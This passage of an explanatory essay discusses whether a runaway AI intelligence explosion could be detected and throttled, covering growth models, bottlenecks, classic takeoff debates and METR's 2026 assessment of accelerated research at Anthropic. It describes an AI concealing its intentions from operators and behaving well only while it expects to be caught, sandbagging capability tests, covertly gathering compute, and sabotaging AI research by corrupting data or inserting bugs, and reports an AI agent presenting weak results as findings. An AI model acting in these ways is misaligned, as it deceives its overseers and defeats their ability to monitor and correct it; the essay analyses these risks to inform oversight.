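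Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, but he is more doubtful about spotting a runaway from growth rates. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued that pattern, it would never reach infinity, though many people would think it was heading there. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, which a few months of data cannot settle. Measurements of AI ability are also noisy, and near the borderline small differences change the outcome completely.

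The borderline may matter less for safety than for mathematics. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would deliver a decade of progress every year, which Ord also considers dangerous.

### The time left to act

The growth equation also quantifies the timing condition behind assumptions 1 and 2, which is that people must detect the acceleration, decide on a response and carry it out before the AI becomes dangerous. In the example with r equal to 2, suppose that the AI becomes dangerous after ten doublings, and that a company needs three months to be sure that growth is accelerating, two months to agree on a response and one month to carry it out, for a total of six months. The company has enough time if the first measurable sign comes at the end of the second doubling, when 9.6 months remain, but not if it comes at the end of the fourth, when only 4.5 months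 remain.

Even if the company acts in time, the software it has to restrain is by then almost six times as efficient as when the sign appeared.

The condition shows why a quick, partial response can work better than a slow, complete one. Suppose the sign comes at the end of the fourth doubling, but the company has agreed in advance to halve the compute for automated research at once while it investigates. If λ is 1, the remaining 4.5 months become 9, which is enough for the full response. If λ is ½ because AI researchers duplicate much of each other's work, halving the compute stretches the time by a factor of only 1.41, to 6.3 months, which is still barely enough. The company would have to accept some false alarms, since it would slow down before it knew whether the acceleration was real.

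The condition is much easier to meet with steady exponential growth. If every doubling takes six months, three years rather than 4.5 months remain after the fourth doubling. Anything that keeps growth from accelerating therefore also makes monitoring and deliberation more useful.

### Brakes that may already exist

Some people think that obstacles within AI research will make a runaway intelligence explosion unlikely even without a throttle or monitoring. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond humans. One is that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinarily good evidence.

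Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Keeping computer chips improving at the same pace took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so replacing the people with AI will not remove it. He is right, but the growth equation already includes this effect as β. Estimates of r are attempts to determine whether the growing supply of AI researchers outweighs it, which remains an open question.

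Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. An algorithm that has to complete several processes can't be faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not change, the whole becomes only ten times as fast, but Ord considers a tenfold speed-up dangerous. The limit would also be higher if researchers could partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses, AI that could do nine-tenths of research tasks in unlimited amounts would raise research output by a factor of up to about 370.

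He also points to physical limits. Transistors are close to the size of atoms, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. These limits would hold back an explosion that needed better hardware, but a software loop could make some progress before reaching them.

His last reason is that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power came with only linear improvement. But Ord uses the chess example to show that the same progress can be called linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises by the same number of points every year also multiplies its odds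 against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth.

Thorstad makes a stronger point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's evidence was the gap between Alan Turing's machines and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad replies that a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, doesn't show that the pattern will last for many generations. By the same logic, slow growth today doesn't show that growth will stay slow.

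Compute for experiments is a more specific limit. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. If the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips for experiments doesn't, they may have little to do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra thinking can replace extra compute. In their basic model, thinking replaces compute easily, and an explosion could go ahead with fixed compute. In a version that accounts for the growing size of the experiments that leading developers need, thinking hardly replaces compute at all, so more researchers would achieve little without more compute.

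The design of a throttle depends on which side of this disagreement is right. A fixed cap on compute fails if extra thinking easily replaces compute, as in the example with r equal to 2, but works well if research can't expand without more chips. Nobody knows yet which is closer to the truth. A developer could learn more by randomly assigning extra compute to some teams and extra researchers to others, though this would be expensive.

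A lack of data may also slow a takeoff. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, presents the argument of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He argues that much of the relevant knowledge exists only in the heads of AI researchers and chipmakers, or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and talked through the job, gathering enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He thinks delays of this kind would add several years to a takeoff.

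Davidson replies that people learn from very little data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so a far more efficient way of learning must be possible, and automated researchers might find it quickly. He also expects money to help, since AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers, is less sure. He said that there are only so many top experts to hire, and that going too fast produces slop. Both sides expect AI to get past the problem eventually, some within months and others in five years, twenty or more, and a longer delay would leave more time to apply a throttle.

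Nobody controls these brakes, which limits their value as safety measures. A developer can't tighten them in an emergency and has strong commercial reasons to loosen them.

### What AI researchers could do in mid-2026

One brake depends on the abilities of current AI. If AI can write code but can't judge which research is worth doing, people remain part of every research cycle. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public, so it could not look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

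They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. It completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The AI started in sensible directions, much like those of the human researchers. It then ruled out ideas using small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Within ten hours it gave up its most ambitious aims in both projects, and it never fundamentally changed course again. It spent less than half of its budget for running the model. As instructed, it asked other AI systems to review its drafts, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. It usually added a caveat and continued.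 In a further run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Still, the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain them. The result is good evidence that in mid-2026 a developer could not hand whole research projects of this kind to an AI and expect useful answers.

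But AI can speed up the people running a project even if it can't run one alone. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate this speedup from a figure that Anthropic had published. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Researchers think, read, plan and talk to each other as well as code, so eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research. Kwa assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of 8^½, or about 2.8.

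This answer hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it mostly can't, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to other tasks, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast. With more time for those other tasks, their total output would be 2.75 times as high. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, at a little over four times the old speed, and their output would be about 3.1 times as high.

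The weak point is that AI may use more lines of code than a person would to do the same thing. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code then gives a gain in researchers' output of about 2. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some of them may do it mainly because it is fun. But AI surely helps somewhat with work other than coding. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

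Overall progress speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because it also depends on compute. Under a rule of thumb that Kwa borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make overall progress about 1.77 times as fast, so two years of progress would take under fourteen months. Compute is also growing roughly threefold a year. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast, with AI's own contribution accounting for only a doubling. A throttle based only on that contribution would miss most of the acceleration.

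The rejected papers are compatible with the eightfold rise in code, because AI did the engineering well in the shadow evaluations and Kwa's figures mostly measure engineering. Together, these results suggest that in mid-2026 AI was making human researchers much more productive, but the researchers still made most of the important judgements.

That may no longer be true. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their test with two of Anthropic's, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Wasted budgets and ignored instructions look like faults that newer models could fix, but poor judgement about what counts as good research may last longer. Kwa's figure of 2.5 and Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% also rest on evidence from earlier models, and both are probably too low by now if the trends behind them have continued.

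## A sudden leap inside a small project

A throttle is least likely to work if one group's system goes from unimpressive to far above human level before anyone outside the group notices. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is slang for such a leap.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would spend millions on a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It would keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

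The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of almost everyone else, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

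Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead. Quality might depend on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, early wins might make later wins easier, or rivals might learn little about each other's work. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure what recursivity meant, and he saw no reason early wins would help an AI more than they help a team of people with good tools.

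Yudkowsky gave fuller reasons in 2013. He argued that gains in intelligence had not become exponentially harder, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalents. He imagined that by the time an AI had used up the quick gains from better software and more computers, it would be clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver within three days, and use them to build molecular factories that make faster computers.

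Both arguments rest on very few cases. Engelbart's loop was weak, since a better mouse does little to speed up the invention of the next one. The evolutionary record suggests that there was no barrier between apes and humans, but it can't show whether there is one above human intelligence.

### Whether a weaker version gives warning

In an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected rapid change but plenty of warning. They disagreed about whether a weaker version of a dangerous AI would come first and matter.

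Christiano reasoned that if a system could run away in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have done so years before. Developers want their systems to be useful, so they would use the weaker versions. He thought big jumps happened in neglected areas, such as the game of Go, where a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and would be rare in an industry that had already invested trillions. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly better ones, and predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

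Yudkowsky agreed that there is always some precursor, but he didn't think it had to be a useful warning. The uranium pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that could fly and was only 80% slower. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, by his rough figure, but they have got nowhere near 10% of the way to the Moon.

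He also described a jump that would defeat many kinds of monitoring. Suppose an AI can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, but does nothing suspicious because it expects to get caught. A slightly better AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason to hold back. A small gain in the ability to conceal thus changes the behaviour completely, and the operators have seen only good behaviour until then. Testing how well the AI can conceal things might reveal the gain, but only if the AI tried its best on the tests.

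Christiano conceded that he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Suppose AI could double the output of AI research after one year, quadruple it after two and multiply it by eight after three. If developers use it throughout, output doubles each year. If a ban keeps them from using it until the end of the third year, output jumps eightfold on the day the ban ends. A developer can avoid this jump by loosening the throttle in stages, but that is harder when the ban covers rivals who all want to be first on the day it ends.

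### Byrnes's brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it works like a human brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a sudden leap would not require recursive self-improvement. He does not believe that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever be able to do something like found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He expects that a different kind of AI will be able to, once someone discovers what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

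Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm running on 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain must fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets with this one design, unmodified. A person can learn to operate a new kind of robot by remote control with the same brain and a few hours of practice. Byrnes thinks an AI with a comparable algorithm could pick up any job in the same way, without anyone developing a special version for it.

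He guesses, based on what the brain seems to compute, that human-level AI would need roughly one gaming graphics card, even for training. That would be a thousandth of the compute developers were using to train language models in 2022.

He also guesses that it would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, to get from the point where this AI first looks relevant to superintelligence. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. The *AI 2027* scenario, which starts from language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

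The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human writing, so it becomes useful early, but it is unclear how to take it far beyond what humans know. Byrnes's AI would have to build its understanding from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. Byrnes expects the same pattern with his AI, because any obstacle that could stop it above human level would probably have stopped it earlier. Developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

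One reply, in the spirit of Christiano, is that developers would use these tricks earlier to make up for other weaknesses, so progress would be smooth. Byrnes answers that smooth progress would need a bottleneck that lets an AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He therefore puts the whole transition at two years or less. At the extreme, a system might pass both points in the same week, during a single training run.

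The brain shows that a compact, efficient learner is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that the last stretch of research will be short. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune brains, and a short recipe can be very hard to get right. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator and a clear result at the end of every game, while scientists and company founders have neither. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies rarely come years later than they could have, although he names a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases.

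If he is right, monitoring designed for language models would miss almost everything. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI, so he thinks governments would gain little from knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs. Laws that apply above some amount of training compute wouldn't cover it. Sales wouldn't reveal it either, because the AI would be less useful than language models until shortly before the leap, and its developers would rather improve it than sell it. Even a good test could soon be out of date, because the AI would keep learning and might understand next week what it couldn't today.

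A limit on automated AI research would do little if human researchers did the decisive work. Byrnes sees only one realistic way to slow down, which is for a group with a long lead to keep its algorithm secret and use the lead for testing. He thinks this would gain months at best. He also complains that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, who can truthfully say that they don't like language models either.

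### Speed against stealth

LaForge argued that a runaway AI would have to choose between speed and stealth, because people would notice it gathering hardware. This is true of growth that requires more chips. Suppose an AI does the work of 1,000 researchers on 10,000 chips and needs to do the work of a million. At the same efficiency, it would need 10 million chips. At about a kilowatt each, they would use as much electricity as ten large nuclear reactors produce, which nobody could hide. But if its software became 1,000 times as efficient, the original 10,000 chips would be enough and its electricity use would stay the same.

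Salib makes a similar distinction. To get better hardware, an AI would have to take many complicated steps in the physical world, perhaps including building a chip factory, which would give people a better chance to discover and stop it. Goertzel (2015), in a critical review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, grants that a few brilliant programmers might build an AI in their living rooms. He would be much more shocked if someone suddenly produced a molecular assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, because that would first require hardware advances that people tend to notice.

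A company that already owns a data centre can speed up an AI project without revealing it. In one story Yudkowsky told Christiano, DeepMind uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, and the next generation works on itself. The excited researchers give it ten times as much computing time while they debate whether to alert an outsider, and they decide not to. If the chips come from the company's other projects, satellite images and electricity use would show nothing new. Customers might notice slower service or a late product, but those have many innocent explanations.

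LaForge's trade-off works better against an AI acting without its developer's permission. Such an AI has to take chips from other users or rent them with somebody's money, and the more it takes, the more likely someone is to complain. The trade-off works worst against the developer itself, which doesn't need to hide anything from its own staff. The staff can see which programs run on which chips, so an early warning would depend on whether they understood what they saw and told anyone.

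### Goertzel's case for openness

Goertzel, who was developing an open-source AI, thought progress could be fast. He expected much less than 16 years to pass between human-level AI and the transformation of the world. But he doubted that a small group would make such progress alone. Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving progress by 2015, and he thought advanced AI was emerging gradually from a huge, loosely coordinated network of people and institutions. This is close to Hanson's view that progress needs thousands of small insights.

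Goertzel mainly criticised Bostrom's idea of a tightly controlled international project, whose scientists might have to live in isolation. He thought it extremely unlikely that such a group would be the first to reach superintelligence, and he feared what would happen if governments tried to arrange it. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the plan "the highway to tyranny" because whoever had the guns and money would control the chosen few. He also argued that stopping all advanced technology would require a global police state, and that stopping only AI would give up a possible defence against other dangers, such as engineered diseases.

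Goertzel thought that AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which need special materials and expensive machinery and have no everyday commercial use. The difference in materials and machinery has shrunk since 2015, because the leading language models also need special chips and expensive data centers. It would grow again if the gaming card Byrnes describes were enough for advanced AI.

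Goertzel wanted many groups to develop AI in the open, so that several AIs would balance each other. He accepted that terrorists or a dictator could copy the code, but expected them to progress more slowly than everyone else. Byrnes thinks that publishing the code would make the leap even more sudden, because any small group with a few chips could then combine the published pieces. Openness makes it easier for outsiders to notice acceleration (assumption 1), but it can also increase the number of developers that a throttle has to cover (assumption 4). The second effect is small if only a handful of companies can afford the hardware, but it probably matters more than the first if almost anyone can.

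### An AI that declines to build its successor

An AI might also be able to make the leap but refuse. Salib, a law professor, argued in May 2024 that an AI would have trouble trusting its own successor. Suppose people train an AI to make paper clips, and it learns to do so by bending metal. Because the training rewarded bending, the AI may come to value bending for its own sake. If it then trained a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips and use up the metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

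Researchers have seen small versions of this problem. They trained one AI to open chests with keys when keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Exact copies wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because they would be rivals if each copy's goal is to maximize the amount of metal that it bends itself.

Salib's prediction depends on which of three abilities an AI gains first: recognizing that a more capable successor might not share its goals, improving AI, or aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks recognizing the danger is easiest, because most people can follow the argument, only a few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If he is right, an AI would reach roughly human level, see that it could not trust a more capable AI, and stop before building one. If alignment turned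 out to be easier than improving AI, the AI would not need to stop, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

He admits that people might push ahead anyway, on their own or with narrow AI tools that are unaware of their own goals. He suggests that AIs might sabotage such work by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. That would act as a throttle, but the AI would control it. It would also ruin the developer's measurements, because if research slowed down, nobody could be sure whether the problems had become harder or the AI was interfering.

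Goertzel had raised a different problem nine years earlier. An AI that is willing to build any successor, however different from itself, has more designs to choose from than one that insists on keeping its goals. If AIs compete for power, the less selective ones should therefore tend to produce the winners. Developers may favor them too, since a company whose AI refused to work on the next model would probably retrain it. So far, AI systems have mostly helped with AI research when asked, although they may not yet be capable enough to have Salib's reason to refuse. Even if they did refuse, human researchers could bring about the leap that Byrnes describes without them.

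### The path to late 2026

Events since 2021 have mostly matched Christiano's predictions. Coding assistants improved through a long series of public versions, and companies came to rely on them well before anything like superintelligence appeared. The leading models come from some of the most expensive projects in the world. By October 2026, five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, much of it for data centres, by Bloomberg's count. In 2021 Christiano had forecast trillions in AI investment, and probably in revenue too, before the end. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He later allowed that a trillion dollars might go into AI and that the dangerous system might still be "a weird prototype off to one side", so heavy spending is no longer strong evidence against his view.

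Yudkowsky did better on speed. In 2022 Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A commenter on Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought this was close to a win for Yudkowsky, though perhaps not yet under the bet's exact terms. By their own estimates, a gold medal should roughly double the odds that Yudkowsky's picture is the better one, which is useful but modest evidence.

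The gold-medal scores that two rival companies' models achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are not evidence of a sudden leap. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both models solved the same five problems out of six. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an OpenAI researcher described steady progress from problems that take top humans about 0.1 minutes to problems that take them 1, 10 and then 100 minutes. The two companies also got the same result at the same time, which fits Hanson's view. But the public could not yet use either model, so frequent releases are better evidence against a leap in a small independent project than against one inside a leading company.

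They hardly test Byrnes's view, because he expects the kind of AI he has in mind to look unimpressive until shortly before the leap, and in 2025 he thought it was probably 5 to 25 years away. He also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, which is harder to believe now that they do so much of the engineering in AI research. If intelligence has a simple core, language models might help researchers find it sooner than he expected. The large companies would probably find it first, since they have the strongest models and the most chips. A small group with a public model might also find it, and by Byrnes's estimate the group would not need a data centre to use it.

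## Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026

The fullest public test of Assumption 1, that acceleration would be noticed in time, came in 2026. Anthropic published reports in February and August on how close its Claude models were to automating research. METR reviewed both reports and also spent eleven weeks at the company making its own estimate of how much faster the models were improving.

### The staff survey

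In the February report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, rejects this evidence as inadequate.

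The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

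Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges. Staff could also see from the survey's heading that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether a higher risk level applied, and one table was about abilities "we don't expect to see".

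People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when METR tried again with newer tools. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI, and recruiting gets harder as AI improves. AI probably helps these programmers the most, so leaving them out would make the experiment understate the speed-up. Some of those who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

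METR's more basic objection to the February report was that a developer can rule out full automation and still miss a dramatic acceleration. Suppose AI writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the direction of the research. AI could not replace any of the researchers, but progress could be many times as fast. METR recommended tracking quantities that would change earlier, such as research spending and the efficiency of algorithms.

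It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and the public had used the model for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field. But the review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had.

### Eleven weeks at the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on much better evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money for this work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had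 declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

The team saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not try the models. As Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), one of the most useful things METR learned was when most employees got access to each model. An outsider who tracks only public launches can miss a model that employees are already using to build its successor.

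METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One benchmark is not enough to measure years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch gets round this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

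Here s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If s is 0.2, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, one 10 points better should score 88%, and one 20 points better should score 98%. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. The fitted abilities can then be used to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took some of each one's tests.

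The formula also shows why easy benchmarks stop being useful. A model that improves from 20 to 25 points above a benchmark's difficulty should raise its score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few faulty questions could hide that gain. METR warned that this was increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. Newer models also recognise more often that they are being tested, which weakens measurements that depend on them behaving as usual. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and added that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

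### About twice as fast

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR team concluded, partly from other evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

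The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it allows only for errors in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks in a benchmark, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

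A one-time jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to believe that Mythos was a single leap and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue this. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. On that reading, the acceleration is real but smaller, and part of the year's gain will not repeat.

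The comparison could also mislead if Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, because a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration. AI progress has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. A developer that watched only the growth rate could have mistaken a good new training method for the start of a runaway intelligence explosion.

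Still, METR's result doesn't look like wishful thinking. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate of 1.9 is good evidence that something has changed, but weak evidence of how much, since the true figure could be 1.3.

News reports made the finding sound broader than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR was much less sure how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended work, where Claude had performed very poorly in the shadow evaluations in mid-2026.

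### How much of it was due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews show why they might disagree. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result, and the result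 may be useless.

METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers had seen "signs of life". In October, people were therefore still part of every cycle of the research loop and could stop it, which is reassuring about the throttle.

The 80% may be too high for another reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. This is separate from the compute for training its final models, which METR had considered. He uses a model from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, to calculate that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

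Suppose AI triples the effective labour and the company triples its research compute to match. Progress is then three times as fast. Without the extra compute, it would be only 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Whether the rest counts as "due to AI" is partly a matter of definition, since the company might not have bought the extra compute if AI had not made it worthwhile. But the distinction matters for a throttle, because if Tadepalli is right, a cap on research compute would have prevented a good part of the acceleration. He concludes that his result favours such regulations.

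He also casts doubt on an argument in Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson reasoned that Anthropic's labour had grown much faster than before and its compute had not, yet progress had doubled. He concluded that the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks, which predict that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute, must be wrong. But if compute for experiments also grew faster, the same data are compatible with a tight bottleneck. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement because it knows how much compute its experiments used, while outsiders can only assume that it followed its incentives.

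### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe them in general terms. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key measurements from intermediate stages, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for the future than the figure of 1.9, but readers cannot check it.

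Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

The explanation is a reasonable argument against publishing the full text, because a public guide to faster self-improvement would increase the number of developers that a throttle has to cover. But Anthropic could still let a government or a second auditor read the full text in confidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company.

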